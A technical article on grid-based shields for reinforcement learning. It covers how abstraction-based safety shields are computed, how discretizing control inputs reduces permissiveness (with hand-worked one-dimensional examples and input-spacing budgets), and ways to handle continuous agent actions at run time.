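# Discretized control inputs in grid-based shields for reinforcement learning

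## How a grid-based shield is computed and where the sampled actions enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control a system by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the system's state, such as a car's position and speed, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many steps it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Actions may come from a finite list, such as the legal moves in a board game, or they may be continuous, such as a motor voltage or steering angle that can take any value within a range. An agent with continuous actions outputs one real number for each quantity it controls.

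Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, but some errors are unacceptable on a real machine. Subtracting reward for every accident helps but doesn't guarantee safety. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to keep a ball bouncing, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop bouncing. The strategy it learned had a low total penalty but was still unsafe.

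A shield is a separate component that stops the agent from carrying out dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning with two requirements: the shield must guarantee safety, and it must forbid only actions that could endanger it. The paper's running example is a 100-litre water tank whose inflow valve, once switched, has to keep its setting for three seconds. Up to two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out, so opening the valve can add six litres before it can be closed again. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres. An action counts as safe only if the agent can still avoid every accident afterwards, whatever its surroundings do.

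That question concerns the system's entire future, and a continuous system has infinitely many states for which it must be answered. No algorithm can answer it exactly for nonlinear systems in general. The usual approach is to replace the system with a finite model, solve the problem there by exhaustive computation, and translate the solution back to the original system. *Dionysos.jl* (Calbert, Banse et al., 2024) describes this as abstraction-based control.

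### The finite model

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, who use the method to shield a mobile robot, start from a control system in discrete time:

x' = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the current state, u the control input, w a disturbance such as wind or friction, and x' the state one time step later. States, inputs and disturbances lie in bounded sets X, U and W respectively. The designer specifies a set G of safe states. Ideally, we would compute the largest controlled invariant set inside G, which is the largest set of states in G that some choice of inputs can keep the system inside forever.

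The finite model, or abstraction, is built from a rectangular grid that divides X into cells and an input grid Û, a finite subset of U that usually consists of equally spaced values. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) includes an example of a vehicle that patrols a maze. Its two inputs, rear-wheel velocity and steering angle, each range over [−1, 1]. The abstraction keeps seven values of each (0, ±0.3, ±0.6 and ±0.9), which excludes full speed and gives 49 input pairs with a spacing μ of 0.3.

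The last component is the successor map f̂, which gives a set of cells f̂(c, û) for each cell c and sampled input û. This set must include every cell the system could occupy one step later, from any starting point in c and under any disturbance in W, and it may include others. To compute it, Reissig and colleagues simulate one step from the centre of c. They bound how far from that endpoint trajectories starting elsewhere in c can end, draw a box of that size around the endpoint, and list every cell the box touches.

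In the vehicle example, a cell is 0.2 wide in each position coordinate, so a starting point lies at most 0.1 from the centre in each, and the heading is uncertain by about 0.09 radians. Over one step of 0.3 time units at speed 0.9 with the wheels straight, the padding for the uncertain heading increases the half-width of the position box from 0.1 to about 0.124, so the box no longer fits into one cell. The whole abstraction has 91,035 cells and 37,266,181 transitions, a little over eight successors on average for each cell-input pair. Using one cruder bound for all inputs raised the number of transitions by 16 per cent, and with that abstraction the patrol problem had no solution.

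### The fixed-point computation

Once f̂ is computed, the remaining steps are simple operations on a finite table. Corsi and colleagues take the following algorithm from the control literature.

1. Mark a cell as safe only if it lies wholly inside G. A cell that merely touches an obstacle counts as unsafe.
2. Let S be the set of all cells.
3. Compute CPre(S), the "controllable predecessor" of S: the set of cells c for which some û in Û has f̂(c, û) ⊆ S.
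4. Replace S with those cells of CPre(S) that are also marked safe.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until S stops changing. What remains is the winning region.
6. For every cell c in the winning region, store all the û in Û with f̂(c, û) ⊆ S. This is the safe-action table.

After the unsafe cells are removed from S, each pass of the loop removes the cells from which every sampled input might lead to a cell already removed. A car speeding towards a cliff therefore leaves S long before it reaches the edge. The loop must stop because S only shrinks and the number of cells is finite. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the same computation as starting with the unsafe states and adding dangerous ones until there are no more to add.

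CPre is defined as a game in which the controller picks an input and then an adversary picks any successor cell that f̂ allows. Because the controller moves first, the same û has to work for every state in the cell and every disturbance, even if each state has some input that would keep it safe. An implementation can wrongly accept an input whose successor set is empty, because the empty set is a subset of every S. Reissig and colleagues require the successor set to be non-empty.

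Storing a list of allowed actions for each cell takes a lot of memory. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) therefore merges neighbouring cells that have the same allowed actions into larger boxes and stores the boxes as a decision tree. Merging does not change which actions are allowed in any cell.

### Why the result holds for the real system

A proof about cells is useful only if it carries over to the real system. Reissig and colleagues call the condition for this a feedback refinement relation. The relation links every real state to its cell and must meet two requirements. First, every input available in a cell of the abstraction must be allowed in the real system at every state of that cell. Second, whenever the real system moves under that input, the cell it lands in must be among the successors in the abstraction. If both hold, a controller for the abstraction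 also works on the real system by finding the current cell, looking up an input and applying it. They also prove the converse, that if every controller for the abstraction carries over in this way, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation.

Calbert and colleagues point out that the method is limited to controllers that are constant within each cell, and that the successor sets become large where trajectories drift apart. Looser relations let the input vary with the exact state, and some of them don't need an input grid.

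A short induction shows that the shield is sound, meaning that whatever it allows is truly safe. Suppose the current state lies in a winning cell c and the shield applies some û from the table's entries for c. The next state lies in one of the cells of f̂(c, û), all of which belong to the winning region. The table therefore has at least one entry for that cell too, and the same argument applies at every later step.

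The argument applies only to the sampled inputs. Each û is an input the actuator can produce, and its guarantee covers the effect of that input on every state in the cell. Sampling fewer inputs yields fewer guarantees but does not make any of them false.

The 2023 shield of Brorholt and colleagues samples starting states. It simulates a few evenly spaced points from each cell and records where they land, without bounding where the whole cell can go, so it may miss a successor. On one grid for the bouncing ball, two points per dimension gave a shield under which the ball died in at least one test run. With four, a million episodes under an agent acting at random produced no violation, which is strong statistical evidence of safety but not a proof. On a finer grid, the simulations took 19 minutes, while a method that bounds the successors rigorously took 41 hours.

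### What the sampling loses

The input grid reduces completeness, the ability to find every state and action that is in fact safe. CPre requires some û in Û to work, which is a stricter condition than requiring some u in U to work. Suppose every state in a cell needs a braking force between 0.4 and 0.5, but the input grid offers only 0.3 and 0.6. The cell is safe in reality, but it drops out of the winning region. Other cells that relied on reaching it may then drop out too. The size of the loss depends on the system, and for a one-dimensional plant it can be calculated by hand.

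The table entries for cells that survive also omit every safe value between the samples. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) states more generally that the actions a method can verify as safe are a subset of the safe actions, which are a subset of all actions.

Corsi and colleagues note that a finer discretization makes the shield more permissive but the model larger. Smaller cells reduce the padding in f̂, but only a denser input grid can add a braking force of 0.45. A denser input grid requires much more computation when there are several inputs. Halving the spacing in the vehicle example gives 13 values for each input and 169 pairs instead of 49, and the time to compute CPre once grows with the number of transitions. Sometimes the problem is the choice of coordinates. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports extreme cases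 in which no rectangular grid yields a safe strategy in the original coordinates, but a simple grid suffices after a change of coordinates.

Adding values to an existing input grid can never shrink the winning region, as long as the cells and the successor sets of the old inputs stay the same. Any cell that passed the CPre test with the old list still passes it with the longer one in every round of the loop, so the final S contains the old one. Replacing the list with a different one can shrink the region, even if the new list is denser. Going from a spacing of 0.3 to 0.2 on [−1, 1] increases the number of values from seven to eleven but removes 0.3 and 0.9, so a cell that depended on one of them may drop out of S. Subdividing the spacing, for example from 0.3 to 0.15, avoids this because it keeps all the old values.

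For safety requirements, there is always a largest table, often called "most permissive" in the literature, because allowing every action that either of two safe tables allows gives another safe table. (Requirements such as eventually reaching a goal lack this property.) The fixed-point algorithm finds the largest table only relative to the abstraction, meaning that it allows every sampled input that the successor map can certify. A blocked action may therefore be safe in reality. In their proof of minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues show that if the shield blocks an action, that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, though the actual environment may be a different one.

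### Continuous actions at run time

The input grid also matters when the shield checks an agent's actions. Under the rule of Corsi and colleagues, the shield passes an action on if it is in the set of allowed inputs for the current state, and otherwise substitutes a member of that set, preferably the nearest. With the true set of safe inputs, this would be the least intrusive shield possible. But a safe-action table contains only isolated points, and an agent that outputs real numbers will almost never hit one exactly. A proposal of 0.31 is replaced even if the table lists 0.3, so the rule, applied literally, changes nearly every action. Deep inside the winning region the change is small, at most half the input spacing for a proposal between two neighboring grid inputs that are both listed. Near the boundary few inputs are allowed, and the nearest may be far from the proposal.

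Allowing every action that lies between two safe samples is unsound. A robot in front of a pillar may be able to pass on the left or the right but collide if it drives straight ahead. The successor check is a sound alternative that allows an off-grid action if every possible next state from the exact current state lies in the winning region, where the table always holds a safe input for the following step. Unlike a table look-up alone, this check requires a bound on the next state at run time.

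Brorholt et al. and Corsi et al. use "pre-shielding" to mean applying the shield while the agent learns, and "post-shielding" to mean applying it only to the finished agent. Koenighofer et al. use the terms for the shield's position in the loop. Their pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, while their post-shield corrects the action the agent has chosen and can be active during training.

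The other choice is how to alter an action, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions. Masking works well with a safe-action table if the agent picks from the input grid, because it only has to set the probabilities of the unlisted inputs to zero and rescale the others. For continuous agents, Krasowski and colleagues propose mapping the agent's full range of outputs onto a box of safe actions with the same centre, but a table of isolated points does not provide such a box.

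## A one-dimensional plant worked by hand

Control engineers call the system that a controller acts on the plant. A plant with one state x, one input u and one disturbance w is small enough to shield by hand:

x' = 1.5x + u + w

The input ranges over [−1, 1], the disturbance over [−0.1, 0.1], and the safe set is the interval [−1, 1]. Without control, the plant is unstable because every step multiplies the distance from zero by 1.5. A continuous input can still keep it safe from any starting point in the safe set. The hardest case on the right is x = 1, where the state would move to 1.5 and the disturbance could add 0.1. The input must then be −0.6 or lower, which is within the actuator's range. The whole interval [−1, 1] is therefore a controlled invariant set, and if any part of it is missing from a shield's winning region, the discretization is the cause.

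Ten cells of width 0.2 cover the safe set, from [−1, −0.8] to [0.8, 1]. From any state in the cell [l, l + 0.2], the input u leads to a state between 1.5l + u − 0.1 and 1.5l + u + 0.4. This interval has length 0.5 for every cell and input. The plant multiplies the cell's width by 1.5, which gives 0.3, and the disturbance adds 0.2. The problem is symmetric about zero, so the calculations below cover only the five cells on the right. Reversing the signs gives the results for the other five.

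All intervals include their endpoints. An input passes if the interval of next states lies inside the union of the remaining cells, and the interval may touch the edge of that union. This is safe because a state on the edge between a remaining cell and a removed one can use the remaining cell's entries.

### Three input grids

With the input grid {−1, 0, 1}, the calculation for the right half looks like this:

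| Cell | Next states under −1 | Next states under 0 | Safe-action table |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | [−1.1, −0.6] | [−0.1, 0.4] | 0 |
| [0.2, 0.4] | [−0.8, −0.3] | [0.2, 0.7] | −1, 0 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | [−0.5, 0] | [0.5, 1] | −1, 0 |
| [0.6, 0.8] | [−0.2, 0.3] | [0.8, 1.3] | −1 |
| [0.8, 1] | [0.1, 0.6] | [1.1, 1.6] | −1 |

From each of these cells, input 1 can push the state past the right edge of the safe set, so none of the five lists includes that input. Every cell has at least one input in its list, so the first round of the fixed-point computation removes no cells, and all ten are winning.

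Now take away the zero, which leaves {−1, 1}.

1. From [0, 0.2], the input −1 leads to [−1.1, −0.6] and the input 1 leads to [0.9, 1.4]. Both intervals stick out of the safe set, so this cell and its mirror image [−0.2, 0] fail. The other eight cells pass.
2. The eight cells form two pieces, [−1, −0.2] and [0.2, 1], with a hole between them. Under the input −1, the cells [0.4, 0.6], [0.6, 0.8] and [0.8, 1] lead to [−0.5, 0], [−0.2, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.6], all of which overlap the hole. Only [0.2, 0.4] passes, since its next states, [−0.8, −0.3], lie wholly inside the left piece. Two cells remain, [0.2, 0.4] and [−0.4, −0.2].
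3. From [0.2, 0.4] the next states still fill [−0.8, −0.3], but the only cell left on that side is [−0.4, −0.2]. Both cells fail and the winning region is empty.

A controller that can bring the state back from x = 1 cannot hold it near zero, because its smallest input is too large. The two middle cells, where the continuous problem is easiest, fail first, and the edge cells fail one round later.

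The grid {−0.6, 0.6} also has two values and no zero. Under −0.6, the five cells on the right lead to [−0.7, −0.2], [−0.4, 0.1], [−0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.7] and [0.5, 1]. These intervals all lie inside the safe set, so all ten cells are winning again. The result therefore depends on which inputs are sampled as well as how many.

The last of those intervals only just fits, and it would fail under a stricter convention. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) count a cell as a successor if the closed interval of next states touches it, and they treat the outside of the state space as one more cell. Under their convention, the two outermost cells fail with samples at ±0.6, and the other eight win. Moving the samples to ±0.61 makes all ten cells win again.

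### A budget for the input spacing

One inequality explains these results. Let the plant have slope a (here 1.5), cells of width h and a disturbance of at most W in either direction, and keep the safe set [−1, 1], which has width 2. From a cell with centre m, the input u produces an interval of next states with centre a·m + u and length a·h + 2W. It fits inside the safe set exactly when its centre is no further from zero than 1 − (a·h + 2W)/2. The inputs that work for the cell therefore form an interval around −a·m whose length is

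2 − a·h − 2W

A grid with spacing μ cannot step over a closed interval of length μ or more. Every cell thus finds a usable sample if

a·h + 2W + μ ≤ 2

provided that the grid extends far enough. For the outermost cell on the right, the largest input that works is 1 − a − W, and the grid must contain a value in that cell's usable range. The same goes for the outermost cell on the left. If both have a sample, so does every cell between them, because its range of usable inputs lies between theirs and cannot fall off the end of the grid.

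For this plant the budget is 0.3 + 0.2 + μ ≤ 2, so the spacing μ can be at most 1.5. The grid must also have a value in [−1, −0.6] and another in [0.6, 1]. The grids {−1, 0, 1}, with spacing 1, and {−0.6, 0.6}, with spacing 1.2, meet both conditions. The grid {−1, 1} has spacing 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.5.

The inequality is sufficient however the samples and cells line up, but it is not always necessary. The pair {−0.8, 0.8} has spacing 1.6 and violates it, yet it keeps all ten cells because zero is an edge between two cells. The usable inputs are [−0.9, 0.6] for the cell [0, 0.2] and [−0.6, 0.9] for its mirror image, and each range contains one of the two samples. The usable inputs for a cell centred on zero would be [−0.75, 0.75], which contains neither sample.

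The budget can also be derived by treating input rounding as a disturbance. Suppose a continuous controller computes an ideal input and a device rounds it to the nearest grid value. *Stabilization of discrete-time piecewise affine systems with quantized signals* (2015) models the rounding error as an extra disturbance term and requires the set of next states, enlarged by every possible error, to stay inside the state region. Here the error is at most μ/2 in either direction, so replacing W by W + μ/2 in the condition a·h + 2W ≤ 2 gives the budget again. In this plant, sampling the input with spacing 0.2 uses up as much room as doubling the disturbance from 0.1 to 0.2.

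The condition on the outermost cells can fail even when the spacing is well below its limit. According to *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the usual construction takes all multiples of the spacing that lie in the input range, so the samples spread out from zero. At spacing 1 this gives {−1, 0, 1} and ten winning cells. At spacing 0.55 it gives {−0.55, 0, 0.55}, because the next multiple, 1.1, is out of range. None of these inputs is strong enough for the outermost cells. From [0.8, 1], for example, the input −0.55 can lead to 1.05, outside the safe set. The two outermost cells drop out, the remaining eight survive every later round, and the shield loses a fifth of the safe set.

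### A tighter safe set

The largest spacing that the budget permits shrinks with the safe set. Suppose the same plant has to stay in the band |x| ≤ 0.3. Six cells of width 0.1 cover this band. With continuous inputs, every state in the band is safe, since an input of −0.25 is enough at x = 0.3. The available width is now 0.6 instead of 2, so the budget becomes 0.15 + 0.2 + μ ≤ 0.6, and the spacing μ can be at most 0.25.

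The inputs that work for the three cells on the right are:

| Cell | Usable inputs | Samples at spacing 0.25 | Samples at spacing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.1] | [−0.2, 0.05] | 0 | 0 |
| [0.1, 0.2] | [−0.35, −0.1] | −0.25 | none |
| [0.2, 0.3] | [−0.5, −0.25] | −0.5, −0.25 | −0.5 |

At spacing 0.25, every cell has a sampled input that keeps the state in the band, so the whole band is winning. At spacing 0.5, the cell [0.1, 0.2] and its mirror image [−0.2, −0.1] have no such input and are removed in the first round. In the second round, the input 0 takes [0, 0.1] to [−0.1, 0.25], which overlaps the removed cell [0.1, 0.2], and the input −0.5 takes [0.2, 0.3] to [−0.3, 0.05], which overlaps the removed cell [−0.2, −0.1]. These cells and their mirror images are therefore removed too, which leaves the winning set empty. The grid with spacing 0.5 has five inputs between −1 and 1, two more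 than the grid that kept all of [−1, 1] safe.

The winning region is empty at every cell size. Even if the shield knew x exactly, no sampled input would be safe for a state between 0.133 and 0.2. From 0.15, for example, the input 0 can lead to 0.325 and the input −0.5 to −0.375, both outside the band. This gap and its mirror image cut the band into separate pieces, and each piece can use only one of the samples. One step turns a piece of length ℓ into an interval of length 1.5ℓ + 0.2, which would have to fit inside a surviving piece. That is impossible for the longest piece, because the interval is longer than the piece it came from. The same argument applies to the grid {−1, 1} on the wider safe set, where the gap consists of the states within 0.067 of zero.

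With better placement, the three input values −0.3, 0 and 0.3 give every cell in the band a usable sample. They are too small for the wider safe set, where the outermost cells require a push of at least 0.6. One compromise is to put the samples close together near zero and further apart away from it. Ren and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Logarithmic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems*, space both cells and inputs this way, with each value a fixed multiple of the one before, to make the abstraction smaller. Applied directly to this plant's input, a doubling rule gives 0, ±0.25, ±0.5 and ±1. These seven values are enough to protect both the band and the wider set, whereas an even spacing of 0.25 takes nine.

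### What the shield takes away at x = 0.8

A full winning region does not mean full freedom of action. Return to the safe set [−1, 1] with ten cells and the grid {−1, 0, 1}, and suppose that the state is x = 0.8. This point lies on the edge between two cells, and the look-up here assigns it to the outer one, [0.8, 1]. (A state just above 0.8 gives practically the same figures.)

If the state is known exactly, an input is safe when 1.2 + u + 0.1 is at most 1, so the safe inputs are [−1, −0.3]. An input in the table must be safe for the whole cell, including x = 1, which leaves [−1, −0.6]. The difference of 0.3 is a·h, the uncertainty about the position within the cell after one step has stretched it.

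The input grid {−1, 0, 1} then reduces the remaining interval [−1, −0.6] to the single value −1, so an agent that would otherwise move gently is limited to full force. With spacing 0.2, the table would list −1, −0.8 and −0.6. Even with an infinitely fine input grid, the table would omit −0.4, which is safe at x = 0.8 but lies outside that interval.

### Three rules for an off-grid action

Suppose a learning agent at x = 0.8 proposes the input −0.4. The shield's response depends on how it compares a continuous input with a finite table.

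| Rule | Inputs the shield accepts at x = 0.8 | What happens to −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest table entry, grid {−1, 0, 1} | −1 | becomes −1 |
| Nearest table entry, spacing 0.2 | −1, −0.8, −0.6 | becomes −0.6 |
| Input boxes, spacing 0.2 | [−1, −0.7] | becomes −0.7 |
| Successor check, all ten cells winning | [−1, −0.3] | passes unchanged |

The nearest-entry rule is safe because the plant receives only inputs from the table, and the table's guarantee covers each of them. However, the substitute can have a very different effect from the agent's input. The agent's −0.4 would have moved the state into [0.7, 0.9], whereas −1 moves it into [0.1, 0.3]. Corsi and colleagues prefer this rule but note that it does not guarantee good long-run performance. They consider how best to choose the substitute an open problem.

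Input boxes change the abstraction so that each sample stands for all values within μ/2 of it, and the successor map must cover the next states for the entire box. Any continuous value in an approved box is then safe, because the fixed-point computation accounted for it. At spacing 0.2, the box around −0.6 is [−0.7, −0.5]. It contains inputs that are too weak for the cell [0.8, 1], so the whole box fails. The boxes around −0.8 and −1 pass and together cover [−1, −0.7]. The closest value to −0.4 in that range is −0.7.

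At this state the boxes do worse than the plain table, which offered −0.6. They do better for a proposal such as −0.87, which passes unchanged, while the nearest-entry rule would shift it to −0.8. The price is a finer grid. A box adds μ to the length of the interval of next states, so the budget becomes

a·h + 2W + 2μ ≤ 2

The largest spacing falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the outermost cells now require an entire box inside [−1, −0.6]. The grid {−1, 0, 1} fails this test because its leftmost box, cut off at the end of the input range, is [−1, −0.5]. The two outermost cells therefore drop out in the first round. The two middle cells drop out in the second, since the middle box [−0.5, 0.5] can now push them beyond 0.8, and the remaining six drop out in the third. With five values at spacing 0.5, all ten cells win again.

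A shield can also keep the original table and compute a range of safe inputs around each entry. For each pair of cell and sampled input, Ait Si and colleagues define a margin, the largest perturbation that can be added to the next states without pushing any of them out of a target set. They use it to measure how much unforeseen disturbance a finished controller can withstand. The margin also works here because changing u by some amount shifts the next state by exactly that amount. In the cell [0.8, 1], the entry −1 leads to [0.1, 0.6], which is 0.4 short of the edge. Every input within 0.4 of −1 is therefore safe for the whole cell. This recovers the full range [−1, −0.6] from a single entry, so the proposal −0.4 becomes −0.6. The winning region does not change.

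In a monotone plant, such as x' = 1.5x + u + w, a larger state, input or disturbance never produces a smaller next state. Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, construct controllers for such plants that permit every input smaller than a permitted one. Their result covers requirements that only limit the state from above, such as x ≤ 1. Applying it to the two-sided set [−1, 1] would be unsafe. For example, the table permits 0 in the cell [0, 0.2], but the smaller input −1 can take the state from there to −1.1. Values between two permitted inputs are still safe, as long as the winning region is a single interval. In the cell [0.2, 0.4], the table lists −1 and 0, and every input between them leads to a state between the two outcomes.

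### Why the successor check is sound, and what it costs

The successor check uses the winning region instead of the table's list. From x = 0.8, the input −0.4 leads to a state in [0.7, 0.9]. Both cells that this interval overlaps are in the winning region, so the shield allows the proposed input.

The proof that this is safe forever adds one case, an accepted proposal, to the induction for table entries. Let S be the winning region and suppose the current state is in S. If the shield accepts the proposal, every possible next state is in S, because that is the condition it checked. If the shield rejects the proposal, it applies a table entry, which also keeps the state in S. The same reasoning applies to the next state, so the state never leaves S.

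The accepted input does not have to be on the grid for the argument to hold. The worst state that −0.4 can produce is 0.9, and from there the table entry −1 leads back to [0.25, 0.45].

No rule that keeps the state inside S can accept more inputs, because for any input that fails the check, some disturbance would carry the state out of S. This matches minimal intervention as Corsi and colleagues describe it, in which a shield may override an action only if disturbances could otherwise push the system out of the region where the shield works.

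However, the successor check accepts only inputs that are sure to keep the state in the winning region S, and S still depends on the input grid. With the grid {−0.55, 0, 0.55}, S was [−0.8, 0.8]. At x = 0.8, the check then accepts only inputs of −0.5 or lower. It rejects −0.4, which could lead to 0.9, outside S. With the grid {−1, 1}, S is empty.

At run time, the shield evaluates the model once per step, widens the result by the disturbance bound, and checks whether all the cells that the resulting interval overlaps are in S. In this example the interval is 0.2 long, so it overlaps at most two cells. A box of next states that is one cell wide in every direction can overlap four cells in two dimensions and 64 in six. For a nonlinear plant, the shield must compute a bound that contains every possible next state, and must do so within one control period.

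The successor check also needs a more precise state than the table look-up. The table uses only the cell, while the successor check can permit more inputs because it uses the exact value of x. If a sensor is accurate only to within 0.05, a reading of 0.8 under −0.4 gives next states in [0.625, 0.975], and the proposal still passes. With an error of up to 0.1, the range widens to [0.55, 1.05], and the shield has to reject the proposal.

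### Where input spacing counts as an error

In the budget, the input spacing takes up room inside the safe set, but it never makes the guarantee less exact. An older line of work treats it differently. Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, look for a model that imitates the plant and that the plant imitates in return, a relation called approximate bisimulation. Each plant state has partners in the model within a distance ε, the precision. Whatever control either side uses, the other must have a control that keeps the partners within ε of each other after the next step, and this must hold whatever the disturbance does. For a linear plant their sufficient condition is

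‖e^(Aτ)‖·ε + μ + η/2 < ε

The matrix A describes the plant in continuous time, τ is the length of a time step, and η is the spacing of the state grid. The factor ‖e^(Aτ)‖ bounds how much one step can stretch the distance between two trajectories. The model rounds the one-step effects of inputs and disturbances to a lattice with spacing μ. In this section's plant, the effect of an input is the input itself, so μ acts as the input spacing.

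With a stretching factor of 1.5, the condition would be 1.5ε + μ + η/2 < ε, which no positive numbers satisfy, so even a finer grid would not help. The theorem applies only to stable plants, and Pola and Tabuada show that this restriction is close to unavoidable. Their example is the uncontrolled system whose state grows at a rate equal to its own value. In any countable model of this system, some symbol must stand for two different states. The distance between those states grows exponentially, so eventually they cannot both be within ε of one symbol. This growing distance does not harm a shield, because the shield reads the current cell at every step and can then choose a different input.

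The difference is large even for a stable plant. With a slope of 0.5 and both grid spacings set to 0.2, the condition requires a precision coarser than 0.6, so guaranteeing that the plant stays inside [−1, 1] would require a controller that keeps the model inside [−0.4, 0.4]. For the same numbers, the shield's budget is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, a quarter of the available width, and all ten cells are winning.

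A proof for plants without disturbances by Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, shows the reason for the extra term. To show that the model can imitate the plant, they must match an arbitrary continuous input with a sampled one, and the mismatch adds μ to the error. To show that the plant can imitate the model, they apply the sampled input to the plant, so there is no mismatch and μ is not needed. A shield requires only this second half of the proof, since every entry in its table is an input that the plant can execute. Ren and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems via Feedback Refinement Relation*, accordingly define the feedback refinement relation without any tolerance for input error.

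With the two-sided relation, Pola and colleagues can conclude, up to the precision, that no controller exists for the plant if none exists for the model. An empty winning region does not permit this conclusion, as the grid {−1, 1} showed. The two-sided relation can require a very fine input grid, however. In their pendulum example, the state grid has 25 points and a spacing of 0.4, which uses up 0.2 of a precision of 0.25. This leaves so little for the input that the torque, which ranges over [−1.5, 1.5], needs a spacing of 0.00015, or 20,001 values.

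Without assuming stability, Saoud and colleagues can prove that a monotone plant has no controller. They build one abstraction from the upper corner of every cell and another from the lower corner. A controller for the upper abstraction also works for the plant, and if the lower one has no controller, neither does the plant. Their bound on the gap between the two includes the cell width times the slope, which would be 0.3 here, but no term for the input spacing. They can omit that term because their requirements limit the state only from above and their input grid always includes the smallest input, which is at least as good as any other. With the two-sided safe set [−1, 1], the strongest push can overshoot, so the controller also needs inputs between the extremes.

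## A quadrotor kept safe with a counted set of control signals

Two input values, −0.6 and 0.6, were enough to keep the scalar plant x' = 1.5x + u + w inside [−1, 1] from all ten of its cells. In *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization*, Yuceel, Tchalakov and Mitra (2026) asked how few control signals, rather than input values, are enough for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. A control signal is an open-loop schedule of inputs for one sampling period, meaning that the controller fixes it at the start and carries it out without reading the state again. The simplest one holds a single input constant for the whole period.

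### How to count signals

Let Q be the set in which the system must stay and T the length of a period. A finite collection of signals of duration T is T-spanning for Q if, for every starting state in Q, some signal in the collection keeps the system in Q throughout the period. The size of the smallest T-spanning collection is r_inv(T, Q). The states that share a signal can form a region of any shape, so this number does not depend on a grid. Every period ends with the state in Q, so a controller can use the same collection forever.

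Invariance entropy is the exponential rate at which this number grows with T:

h_inv(Q) = lim sup (1/T) · ln r_inv(T, Q) as T → ∞

Yao (2026), in *Invariance Entropy in the Dust*, traces the idea to Nair, Evans, Mareels and Moran for discrete-time systems and to Colonius and Kawan for continuous-time ones. Both groups were motivated by limits on communication. A controller that picks one of n signals in each period needs log₂ n bits about the state, which may be more than a digital channel can carry.

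Entropy is a long-run rate, but it also limits every single period. Take a collection that works for a time T₁ and another that works for T₂, and follow each signal from one with each signal from the other. The combined signals work for T₁ + T₂, so r_inv(T₁ + T₂, Q) is at most r_inv(T₁, Q) · r_inv(T₂, Q). Colonius, Cossich and Santana (2018), in *Invariance Pressure of Control Sets*, prove this for a more general quantity that also weights each signal by a cost. If r_inv(T, Q) were below e^(h_inv·T) for even one T, repeating that collection would give a growth rate below h_inv, which is a contradiction. Therefore, for every T,

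r_inv(T, Q) ≥ e^(h_inv(Q)·T)

The scalar plant without its disturbance shows why longer periods require more signals. Over T steps, x' = 1.5x + u multiplies the distance between any two states given the same inputs by 1.5^T. Starting states that share a signal and end inside [−1, 1] can therefore span at most 2/1.5^T, so covering the whole interval takes at least 1.5^T signals. This requires at least two signals for one step, three for two steps, six for four and 58 for ten.

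With the disturbance restored, long periods become impossible. Over five steps without feedback, the disturbance alone can spread a single starting state over an interval 2.64 wide, and Q is only 2 wide. Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, therefore measure the information that a controller must keep receiving as the system runs. For a plant x' = ax + u + w, they also find the exact number of regions that a controller without memory needs. If Q is an interval of width Δq and the disturbance has width Δw, the number is

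⌈|a| · Δq / (Δq − Δw)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The reason is the budget from the hand calculation without its term for the input spacing, which limits the interval that one input can serve to a length of (Δq − Δw)/|a|. In the scalar example this length is 1.2 and Q is 2 wide, so at least two inputs are necessary and the pair ±0.6 is as short as a list can be. The narrower band |x| ≤ 0.3 requires three, the number that −0.3, 0 and 0.3 supplied.

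Stable plants can require more than one input too. In Rungger and Zamani's example, x' = 0.5x + u + w with disturbances of up to 3 in either direction, keeping the state in [−4, 4] takes two inputs, although the necessary information is zero under the older theory for systems without disturbances. They also prove that replacing a plant with an abstraction related to it by a feedback refinement relation never lowers the entropy. The entropy computed on such a grid model is therefore an upper bound for the real system.

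Tomar, Kawan and Zamani (2020) computed such bounds in *Numerical over-approximation of invariance entropy via finite abstractions*. They built a grid-based controller with several safe inputs per cell, then used decision-tree software to choose one input per cell and merge cells that share an input into groups. One test system, derived from a damped pendulum at its upright position, has a known entropy of 2.89 bits per unit of time. At sampling times of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the bound requires at least 2, 3 and 5 signals, and their method found controllers with 2, 6 and 11 groups.

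Factors other than instability can also raise the number of control signals needed. Yao constructed a system whose initial state stores an endless sequence of plus and minus signs. To stay exactly on Q, the control must reproduce those signs, one per unit of time, which takes 2^T signals over T time units, for whole T. But the effect of a wrong sign shrinks as e^(−t), so if the state may stray from Q by any fixed distance, however small, a fixed number of signals suffices for all time.

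### When the hardware fixes the inputs

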